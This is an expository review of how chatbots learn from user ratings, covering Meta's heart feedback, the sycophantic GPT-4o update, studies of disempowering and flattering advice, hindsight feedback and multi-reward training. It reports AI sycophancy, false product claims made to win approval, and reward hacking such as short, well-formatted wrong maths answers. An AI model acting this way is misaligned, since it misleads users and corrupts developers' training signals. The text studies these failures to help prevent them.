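This fault could arise without mixed evaluations. The users who reacted to goodbyes with hearts may have had no complaint, and the training harmed other users, whose conversations ended too soon.

Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. In the aggressive version, the share of responses containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If those responses received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would have raised the overall heart rate by about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. The estimate leaves out goodbyes that don't use the word "bye", but most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone.

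That does not show whether the users who gave the extra hearts also had complaints. Han and colleagues found that their heart reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. An encouraging budget answer that leaves out December could therefore score as well as one that includes it. But nobody asked the users in the test what they disliked, and the helpfulness scores came from a model of annotators' preferences. Meta therefore inferred a conflict without measuring approval and disapproval in the same person.

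### What the hearts did predict

Han and colleagues also had good evidence that hearts contain useful information. They ran ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average heart score with the change in hearts when Meta tested it on users. The correlation was 0.95. A developer with such a reward model can screen out a new version that users would like less before anyone uses it.

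None of those ten versions had trained directly on hearts, but the reward model still seems to have worked for the moderate and aggressive versions, which did. Even a reward model that ranks ordinary chatbots well can fail once a chatbot learns to exploit it. Here, it correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. The average heart score rose by about 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, both within the uncertainty of the live results. But more hearts did not mean a better chatbot in every respect, and better predictions would not have fixed that. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score to approve releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

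The researchers also tested whether a reward model could learn to choose between two responses to the same prompt from individually labelled responses to different prompts. They took a public dataset of paired responses, kept one response from each pair, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the full pairs. Binary ratings can therefore teach a reward model much of what comparisons can, at least when the labels come from careful annotators.

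The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. They counted a user as retained if the user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, and controlled for how many prompts and image requests each user made that first day. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

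Retention reflects users' later judgement better than a click does, but this result doesn't show that earning more hearts keeps more users. People who like chatbots may both give hearts and return. Even if hearts did cause users to return, the aggressive version's increase of 0.028 percentage points in the heart rate would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%. The published results of the live test cover heart rates but not retention.

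### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it pleased or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

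OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer, more cautious account on 2 May listed several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

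The thumbs ratings may therefore have done harm in two ways, by rewarding flattery directly or by taking weight away from a reward that discouraged it, much as the heart reward may have taken weight away from helpfulness at Meta. Memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. To measure how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them while keeping the other changes the same. Neither statement reports such a comparison, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

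Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their instructions did not specifically mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

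The live test was not fully independent of the training. OpenAI judges models in live tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and it had also used thumbs ratings as a reward in training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery without noticing how it harms them, training on those ratings would produce more flattery, and a test that counts them would show an improvement. A larger test of the same kind would show the same improvement with more statistical confidence. The testers' doubts were valuable because the testers weren't judging the model by thumbs ratings.

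Some users may well have liked the update at first and tired of it by the weekend, or enjoyed a flattering reply while distrusting it. But OpenAI reported no second rating from the users in its test, so those who approved and those who later objected could have been different people. The episode is evidence that early approval poorly predicted whether the release was a good idea, but the idea that individual users were conflicted is an inference.

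### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's thumbs ratings show which conversations users approve of. *Who's in Charge?* used more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 to study *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that aren't really their own, or acting in ways that don't fit their values. In one pattern, a chatbot writes a user's romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and tells the user how long to wait before sending them.

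A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the severity of each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For all three kinds, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risk. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't just because users rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about computer code.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The thumbs-up rate was again above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but substantially below average where they had made moral judgements or taken actions that didn't fit their values. In Anthropic's wider sample of conversations, some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

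The classification partly creates the appearance that users approve of such help until they see its consequences. The model often detected harmful actions from expressions of regret, and someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice is unlikely to press thumbs-up. It detected false beliefs partly from statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from people who are pleased. Both groups' ratings would differ from the average even if the harm itself didn't affect how people rated.

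The study also doesn't compare a regretful user's rating with an earlier one from the same user. A user may have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down before or after the advice went wrong. The analysis applies each rating to the whole conversation, so an approving user might have approved of a different part of it. *Who's in Charge?* therefore gives evidence of regret in some users' own words and of approval in ratings, but it infers the change from approval to regret.

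The classification of conversations as risky is also uncertain. More than 95% of the model's classifications were within one severity level of a human's, but a one-level error can turn "mild" into "moderate", which is the boundary the analysis uses. Some users may have good reasons to let a chatbot decide. A person who hates writing thank-you notes and asks for a complete one is not necessarily worse off for sending it unchanged.

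Anthropic did not train a model on these thumbs ratings for the study, but it tested one of the reward models it might use instead. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's decisions or confirming doubtful beliefs. They collected 32 responses to each prompt and used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. Picking from more responses did not much change how often the chosen response was disempowering.

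It is partly reassuring that a reward model with broader goals did not favour the behaviour as the thumbs ratings did. But it also did little to discourage the behaviour, so it could not be relied on to cancel out a thumbs reward that encouraged it. The prompts were deliberately unrepresentative and the grading model was inconsistent, so the result is weak evidence of how often either would happen in ordinary use.

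### How people rate advice that takes their side

Unlike studies of rated conversations, experiments can control what the chatbot says. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the consensus was that the poster had behaved badly, the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

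They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from Reddit and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, everyone rated the quality of the response, how right they had been in the conflict, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

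The table gives the effect of receiving the supportive version, in points on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Quality of response | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled human or AI | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

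People who received supportive responses rated their quality 9% to 15% higher and were less inclined to make amends. They also trusted the adviser more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would tend to reward the responses that made people less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues suggest this has probably happened already, but their experiments changed the instructions given to a finished model and did not train one on the ratings.

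Participants in the live chats modestly preferred support to criticism. They rated support 0.46 points higher, or about 9%, which implies that they gave the critical chatbot roughly 5 out of 7. They didn't reject criticism outright, and a developer who asked for more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down might learn that some of them had found it useful.

The critical chatbot was also an unusually harsh comparison. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. The experiment had no neutral chatbot. The researchers explain that people often took neutral responses as support, but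 without that comparison it's unclear how much of the difference comes from people liking flattery and how much from disliking an unfair rebuke.

This matters most for the participants' own conflicts, which they discussed in live chats, because nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been right to stand their ground, and the critical chatbot would have given them the worse advice. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, so less willingness to apologise was probably a bad result.

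Each participant saw one version and answered all the questions straight afterwards. The same people therefore rated the response's quality and provided the measure of possible harm, which was their unwillingness to apologise. But being unwilling to apologise isn't the same as disapproving of the response. A person who keeps a quarrel going may never regret it, or may regret it without blaming the chatbot. Many participants described the supportive chatbot as objective, fair or honest. If they saw nothing wrong with it, separate positive and negative scales would have recorded only approval. Cheng and colleagues measured a conflict between what people liked and what the researchers thought was good for them or for the other person. They only inferred a conflict within the user's own evaluation.

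### Rating a chatbot before and after the outcome

Observing a change of mind directly requires two ratings from the same person, one before and one after news about the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, collected such ratings in a role-played shopping task. They gave each of 200 participants a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants could not see the products' features and had to ask a chatbot about them. They decided whether to buy, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

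Half the participants used a chatbot trained on *immediate feedback*, given as soon as a conversation ends. The others used one trained on *hindsight feedback*, given after the outcome is known.

| Result | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight-feedback chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the buyer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
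| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was 0 if the participant bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that did not meet the requirement. If the product met the requirement, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the highest possible benefit was 1.

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome. A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that was better for buyers, and might have picked the other because of a tiny difference in ratings. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's first ratings and how much they had benefited, but they did find one for the other chatbot.

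Of the studies in this section, only this one measured both the earlier and the later evaluation in the same people. It shows that a rating can fall sharply when someone learns the result of the advice. The drop does not mean that participants were ambivalent at either point, because they may have gone from full approval to full disapproval.

The size of the change is specific to the task. The participants were not spending their own money on a television they would keep, and the outcome was unusually clear because a product either had the feature or didn't. The second rating came in the same session, so it measured the effect of new information but not the effect of weeks of use or reflection, which might change a real user's mind.

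### Training on simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues also explain why immediate feedback can reward a misleading answer. A user who has just finished a conversation has to predict what will happen next, and the chatbot's answer influences that prediction. In simplified notation, let y be the answer, a the action the user takes after reading it, and U(s, a) the benefit of that action if the true state of affairs is s. The value that the user expects is

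V_now = Σₛ b(s | y) U(s, a)

where b(s | y) is how likely the user thinks s is after reading y. Hindsight feedback uses

V_later = Σₛ P(s) U(s, a)

where P(s) is a probability that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The answer can still increase V_later by leading the user to a better action, but it can no longer do so by making a bad action look good.

Suppose only 20% of televisions like this one have 8K resolution, and a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The chatbot claims that the television has 8K without knowing whether it does, and the user becomes 95% sure of it and buys. The answer's expected value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 under immediate feedback, but 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in hindsight. If the chatbot had admitted that it didn't know, the user would have bought nothing and both values would be 0. Claiming 8K therefore scores higher than admitting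 ignorance under immediate feedback, but lower in hindsight.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. The method in *RLHS* simulates them instead:

1. The chatbot advises a simulated user.
2. The simulated user decides what to do.
3. A language model works out what happens as a result.
4. A simulated judge compares two such episodes, with their outcomes, and picks the better one.

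The researchers generated 10,000 training comparisons in each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. When the judge could not see the outcome, training raised simulated satisfaction but lowered the real benefit, and in the shopping task the average user ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. Both measures improved when the judge could see the outcome.

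Real people evaluated the finished chatbots in the shopping experiment, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had supplied the feedback used to train them. The result therefore shows what can happen when a chatbot learns from simulated approval rather than real users' ratings. Williams and co-authors (2024) had already studied optimisation for simulated user feedback, and Liang and colleagues cite that work among recent evidence of reward hacking in language models.

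Training on shopping alone also changed the model's behaviour on other tasks. On a question-answering test for made-up information, where higher is better, the original model scored 0.41. Hindsight feedback raised this to 0.52, while immediate feedback lowered it to 0.38. On one measure of protecting privacy, hindsight feedback raised the score from 0.62 to 0.71 and immediate feedback lowered it to 0.58. Scores on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, changed much less, from 68.5% to 66.7% after hindsight feedback and to 70.0% after immediate feedback.

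Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback helps even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's errors. But those errors can still produce the wrong reward. If the simulator estimated that 80% of the televisions had 8K, it would score the false claim at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and training would still encourage it. The method works best when outcomes are easy to check. A simulator could run the budget formula and find that the yearly total leaves out December. It would have much more trouble predicting how a friend would react to a blunt message. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not be enough when consequences unfold over a long period.

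Later ratings also reflect luck. If a chatbot recommends a restaurant with excellent reviews and the user visits on a bad night for the kitchen, the user's second rating might be low even though the advice was good. Averaging over many visits would reduce this problem, but a single user who returns to change a rating has made only one visit. The developer would need to ask what went wrong before deciding whether the cause was the advice, the restaurant or bad luck that evening.

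## Training and testing with the positive and negative parts kept apart

A developer who knows that the spreadsheet user liked the tone but disliked the formula would want to encourage the tone and discourage the formula. A single reward can't do both. The simplest change is to train a reward model with a separate output for each aspect.

### A score for each aspect

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of this kind from the chip company Nvidia. About 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness and for four aspects: correctness (all the relevant facts, without errors), coherence (clear and consistent expression), complexity (the expertise the content required) and verbosity (the amount of detail). The four aspects together accounted for 73% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. The rest probably reflects random error and qualities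 that annotators valued but had no scale for, such as warmth.

A year later, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three annotators rate each response on the same five scales. They trained a reward model to output five numbers for each response, using the loss

Σₖ (sₖ − rₖ(x, y))²

where sₖ is the annotators' score on scale k and rₖ is the model's prediction. The spreadsheet answer might get 4 for coherence and 1 for correctness, and the model would learn both.

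Users who give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down don't supply these labels. A team could hire annotators to rate the aspects and add the thumbs rating as a sixth output. But if an annotator scores correctness low and a user gives a thumbs-up, those are two people's opinions, and they don't show whether the user also minded the error. To find out, the team would need reason buttons that accept praise and criticism together, or separate questions for a sample of users.

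A reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2, but only 66.1% when trained on the older HelpSteer data. Both datasets use the same five scales, so separate labels are not enough by themselves. HelpSteer2 had better responses to judge and several annotators for each one.

The five scores also overlap. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, so each accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. Annotators may have cared most about correctness, as Wang and colleagues suggest. They may also have formed an overall opinion and filled in the other scales to match, so that the correctness score partly measures how much they liked the response. A developer can check for this by having annotators rate some pleasant answers with known errors and some curt answers without errors.

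Having separated the scores, the HelpSteer2 team added three of them back together to train a policy:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They picked these weights because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench prompts. If helpfulness stays the same, a response that loses one point for correctness but gains 1.8 for coherence gets about the same reward. After reinforcement learning on this reward, the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight. The team suspects that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. Training on pairs from the same dataset raised the score to 0.632, so the weighted sum may not have caused the drop.

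Later reward models score more aspects of a response. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes ArmoRM, which predicts 19 interpretable scores and would need retraining to add a twentieth. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this retraining with a model that takes the criterion as input along with the response, then writes an explanation and a score. A developer could ask it, "Does the yearly total include all 12 months?" and get a yes or no. The answer is still a model's judgement of the response, so it doesn't show whether the user noticed the missing month or cared about it.

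### A score for each part

Aspect scores show that the spreadsheet answer contains an error, but not where it is. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and co-authors introduced *Fine-Grained RLHF*, which attaches rewards to segments of a response. According to Wu's survey, the feedback concerned relevance, factual accuracy and completeness.

Suppose the spreadsheet user's approval of the explanation is worth +1 and their disapproval of the formula −1. A single reward for the whole response is then 0, and training changes nothing. With a reward for each part, the update is

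Σₜ rₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where rₜ is the reward of the part that contains token t, and ∇ gives the direction that makes the token more likely. The 188 tokens of explanation become more likely and the 12 tokens of formula become less likely. This is the simplest version. Many reinforcement learning methods also pass a reward back to the tokens before it, so some of the blame for the formula can still reach the explanation.

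The developer has to decide how to combine the parts. If every good sentence scores +1 and every bad one −1, a response with ten good sentences and a wrong formula totals 9, while a correct response of three sentences totals 3. The policy would learn to write more sentences. Averaging the scores ranks the short response higher, at 1 to 0.82, but an error still barely lowers the average of a long enough response.

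Part-level labels also fail when the fault is a mismatch between parts. For example, the explanation might promise a monthly total while the formula correctly calculates a yearly one, even though each would be fine alone. When the fault does lie in a particular part, the step-by-step rewards used in maths are an encouraging precedent. But ordinary users rarely label every step, so later methods try to infer the fault's location from what users write.

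### Predicting a spread of ratings

Even with only star ratings, a developer can train the reward model to predict the probability of each rating rather than just the average, using the loss −log p(s | x, y) when response y to prompt x received s stars. A response with ten five-star and ten one-star ratings has the same average, 3, as one with 20 three-star ratings, but the model should predict a standard deviation of 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

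Some reward models output a distribution without learning how ratings spread. For one training method, Wang and colleagues converted each predicted HelpSteer2 score into a *beta distribution*, a curve between 0 and 1. They rescaled the score to a number r in that range and set the curve's two parameters to 24r and 24(1 − r). A score of 2 out of 4 always becomes a single peak at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, even if half the annotators rated the response 4 and half rated it 0. The method calculates the curve from the average score, so the curve adds no information.

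Even a correctly learned spread of stars doesn't separate a conflict within one user from a disagreement between users. For that, the model has to predict positive and negative ratings together. With two scales from 0 to 5, it would assign a probability to each of the 36 possible pairs:

| Users | Pairs the model should predict | Average positive | Average negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have mixed evaluations | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
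| Half approve and half disapprove | (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Half have strongly mixed evaluations and half are indifferent | (5, 5) and (0, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Predicting each scale separately would not distinguish the last two rows, because in both rows half the positive ratings are 5 and half are 0, and the same is true of the negative ratings. Telling the rows apart requires knowing which positive and negative ratings came from the same person, so the data has to come from users who answered both questions. A small sample may not contain enough of these users to estimate 36 probabilities for each kind of response.

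The policy update still requires a single number. A cautious developer might subtract half the standard deviation from the average, which would give the divided response 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the uniformly mediocre one 3. But this penalises a joke that half the users love as much as a broken formula that some users overlook, so the spread is more useful for deciding which responses to investigate than as a penalty.

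### Learning from what the user wrote

A comment can show what to keep and what to change. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University use comments to revise responses. They classified user messages in WildChat and found that in 26.5% the user tried again with some feedback, while 1.25% were praise. For each message with feedback, they had Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) rewrite the response that had prompted it. They then trained the same model with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original.

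Direct preference optimization (DPO) can use a mixed evaluation by treating the original response as rejected and a rewrite as preferred, if the rewrite changes only what the user disliked. DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. If a user liked the explanation that opens a response but disliked the formula after it, the rewrite should keep the explanation word for word. When both responses begin with the same 150 tokens of explanation, those tokens have the same probability in each, so the two effects cancel exactly and training acts on the formula and whatever follows it. If the rewriting model also rewords the explanation, training will push the policy away from sentences the user liked.

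The researchers tested the trained Llama model on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether each user would prefer Llama's response to the one ChatGPT had originally given. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% before training to 52.0% after it. Much of that gain didn't depend on the comments. When the model wrote its new responses without seeing the feedback or its earlier attempt, training on them still raised the win rate to 46.3%. On two standard benchmarks, the comments added about one point or less. Ten people who compared responses preferred the trained model's to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time, but that comparison doesn't show how much the comments contributed.

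Filtering made a much larger difference. Training on all the rewrites improved the user-based results by 2.5 points and the standard results by 3.3, while training on a filtered set improved them by 23.4 and 17.7. The filter discarded low-quality examples and any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. Jin and colleagues needed it because users' comments included harmful requests and contradictions. But with this filter, the final decision to keep a rewrite again depends on a single score. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a model used as a judge often missed corrections that depended on the user's comment, so this kind of filter may discard some of the most useful rewrites.

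Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both the rewrite and the reward model. They show the policy the user's next message, o, and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the response it has already written:

Aₜ = log[π(yₜ | x, o, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another. Here the policy learns to imitate itself as it would have responded with the comment in view. Suppose the user writes, "Clear layout, but the yearly total leaves out December." The probabilities might change like this:

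| Token | Probability without the comment | Probability with the comment | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heading in the layout | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| A word in the greeting | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The end of the cell range | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |

Nobody has to mark the formula, because the policy can infer its location from the comment if it interprets the complaint correctly. Similarly, in the researchers' examples, a request for a more formal email produced strongly negative values on "Hey" and "Just", while an unrelated arithmetic question produced values close to zero.

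Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 conversations. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on all five tests, for example from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following. A 4-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult maths and coding prompts. They think smaller models interpret the comments less reliably.

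The method follows whatever the user asks for, including things they may regret. If someone writes, "Stop criticising my plan," the critical words will receive negative values and the policy will learn to criticise less. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback. In a test with a simulated user who switched from wanting concise, casual answers to wanting detailed, professional ones, the policy soon reversed what it had learned. That is useful when someone has changed their mind, but a user who wants both brevity and detail might make the policy switch back and forth.

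### A weighted sum or a limit

Once the developer has separate scores, they have to decide how to combine them. Most teams use a weighted sum, which again lets a high score on one part offset a low score on another, the trade-off that the separate scores had exposed. The weights also may not reflect how much each score actually affects the total.

In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a judge model that answers yes or no to each criterion. The score for each criterion is how much more likely "yes" is than "no", on a logarithmic scale. For each criterion, they calculated the *reward gain*, the average score of responses that met it minus the average score of those that didn't. The gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion one standard deviation above the average has about 2.5 times the influence of a criterion one below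 it, even if the developer gives both the same weight. For example, warmth will have more influence than formulas if the judge is more confident about warmth.

Rescaling the scores to equalise the gains lowered the share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, even with the true labels. This was partly because stretching a weak score also magnifies its random error. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses. But they defined the correct ranking by how many criteria each response meets, so a missing month would be no worse than a missing greeting.

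Training makes the problems of a badly chosen sum of scores worse because some scores are easier to raise than others. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on maths problems with equal weights for correctness, format and length. In five training steps, the model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which raised the total reward from 1.445 to 1.973 while the correctness score fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

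They then tried a method that regularly raises the weight of any aspect that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. The table gives average results on three maths tests for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | Correctness | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
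| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

A developer who looked only at the last column would choose the fixed weights, which made the model worse at maths than before training. Adaptive weights worked here because correctness lagged. If user approval lagged instead, because users disliked hearing the truth, the same method would put more weight on approval.

A *constraint* instead sets a limit that a response has to meet before its other merits count. Between the correct, plain answer A and the warm, wrong answer B, B had the higher sum once warmth counted for more than 0.8 times as much as correctness. A rule that accepts only responses with a correctness score of at least 0 rejects B, so A wins however much warmth counts.

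That holds only if the rule applies to every response, and the usual methods apply it to an average. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that *Safe RLHF*, which Dai and co-authors introduced in 2023, maximises expected helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a threshold. Applied to the budget, such a method would maximise average warmth while keeping average correctness at 0 or above. Since A scores +1 for correctness and B scores −1, a policy that writes each half the time averages 0. That policy meets the limit and is warmer than one that always writes A, so training would favour it, even though half the users would still get a budget without December.

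The standard training procedure leads to the same place. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives its reward as

Σₖ wₖRₖ + Σⱼ λⱼRⱼ

The developer fixes the weights wₖ on the ordinary aspects, and the procedure adjusts each multiplier λⱼ, raising it while the policy violates limit j and lowering it when the policy is strictly within that limit. With warmth as the ordinary aspect, A's reward is λ and B's is 2.5 − λ, so the procedure finds the weight at which they tie, λ = 1.25. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows the same balance in an experiment that picks the best of several responses. When the multiplier was too low, the selected responses broke the limit on average harm, and when it was too high, they lost helpfulness unnecessarily.

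*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that such procedures guarantee only that the limit holds on average, and that developers can't benefit from that guarantee by averaging a large model's parameters. It proposes a fixed penalty whenever expected harm is above the threshold. That may make training more dependable, but the limit still applies to expected harm across responses.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, apply the condition to each response. Suppose a policy can aim for either correctness, which it achieves 90% of the time, or brevity, which it always achieves, but not both. If each is worth one point, aiming for brevity earns more on average. They prove, in a simplified setting, that training that treats the two rewards equally ends up favouring the easier one, regardless of where it starts. In their experiments, lowering the weight on the easier reward only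 delayed the problem, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

Their remedy is to pay for brevity only when the answer is correct. If c is 1 for a correct answer and a is 1 for a brief one, a reward of this kind is

c + w × c × a

A wrong answer scores 0 however short it is, and a short correct answer scores higher than a long one. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way had a 58% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right, compared with 22% when trained on the plain sum. Its responses were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Li and colleagues report that earlier constrained methods also greatly reduced correctness.

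For user ratings, the equivalent would be to count a thumbs-up only if the response passes a correctness check. This requires a reliable check and a policy whose responses sometimes pass it. If every sampled answer leaves out December, they all earn 0. The developer would then have to write some correct examples first or start with a lower limit.

### Who sets the limit

Even with separate scores, someone has to decide what counts as good enough. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), loosening the limit on harm made the model more helpful and less harmless. The researchers chose a threshold of 1.495 because they considered the resulting balance good. Other people could reasonably choose a different number from the same results.

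A threshold also works only if the score has a fixed meaning. Training on comparisons loses the absolute level of the scores, so "at least 0" would mean something different from one prompt to the next. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to train on ratings instead. For the budget, a direct test that adds up the 12 known monthly figures and checks the total is even better.

Where no direct test exists, errors in the score make the choice harder. If the correctness score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and the limit is 0, A fails 16% of the time and B passes 16% of the time. Raising the limit to 1 cuts B's pass rate to about 2%, but A then fails half the time. If the policy samples 16 versions of B with independent score errors, there is about a 94% chance that at least one passes a limit of 0, and its warmth may then make it win.

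The developer is usually best placed to set limits on faults that users can't see when they rate, such as a wrong formula or an invented source. Subject experts can say which errors matter, and users' later judgements can show which ones caused trouble. Users are better placed to weigh tone against length, because they can see both. A team could therefore set a minimum standard for correctness and let users choose among the responses that meet it.

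Some aspects of a response are hard to class as positive or negative. Blunt criticism of a business plan is unpleasant for the user but may save them a lot of money. Somebody has to decide whether a response that omits the criticism is merely gentle or fails to answer the question. The developer should record that decision and the reasons for it, because a threshold that appears only in the training code is as hard to question as a hidden weight.

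### What excluding mixed ratings removes

A quicker option is to drop the mixed ratings or give them less weight. Like a consistency filter, this makes mixed evaluations rarer in the data. It can also remove the examples that show how much each aspect matters.

Suppose users judge the budget answer on clarity and correctness, and the developer keeps only the clear verdicts:

| Explanation | Formula | User's evaluation | Kept? |
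|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Right | Liked | Yes |
| Clear | Wrong | Mixed | No |
| Muddled | Right | Mixed | No |
| Muddled | Wrong | Disliked | Yes |

In the remaining data, every clear answer is right and every muddled answer is wrong. A reward model could fit these examples perfectly by looking only at clarity, and would then give a high score to the answer that leaves out December. Giving the mixed examples a tenth of their normal weight would keep some of the evidence that clarity and correctness can differ, but about ten times as many mixed examples would be needed for the same effect on training.

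Common data-cleaning methods do something similar. HelpSteer2 recruited two more annotators when the first three differed widely about a response's helpfulness, then kept the three ratings that agreed best. If five people gave 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, the two low ratings would disappear and the response would look uncontroversial. The team also removed the roughly 10% of samples whose annotators still disagreed by more than two points. They acknowledge that such differences can reflect personal preference as well as mistakes.

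To train on pairs, they also discarded any pair whose responses had the same helpfulness score. This left 7,221 of about 10,150 training pairs, a loss of 29%. Some of the tied responses were probably similar in quality throughout. Others may have been like A and B at the weight where they tie, each much better than the other in a different respect.

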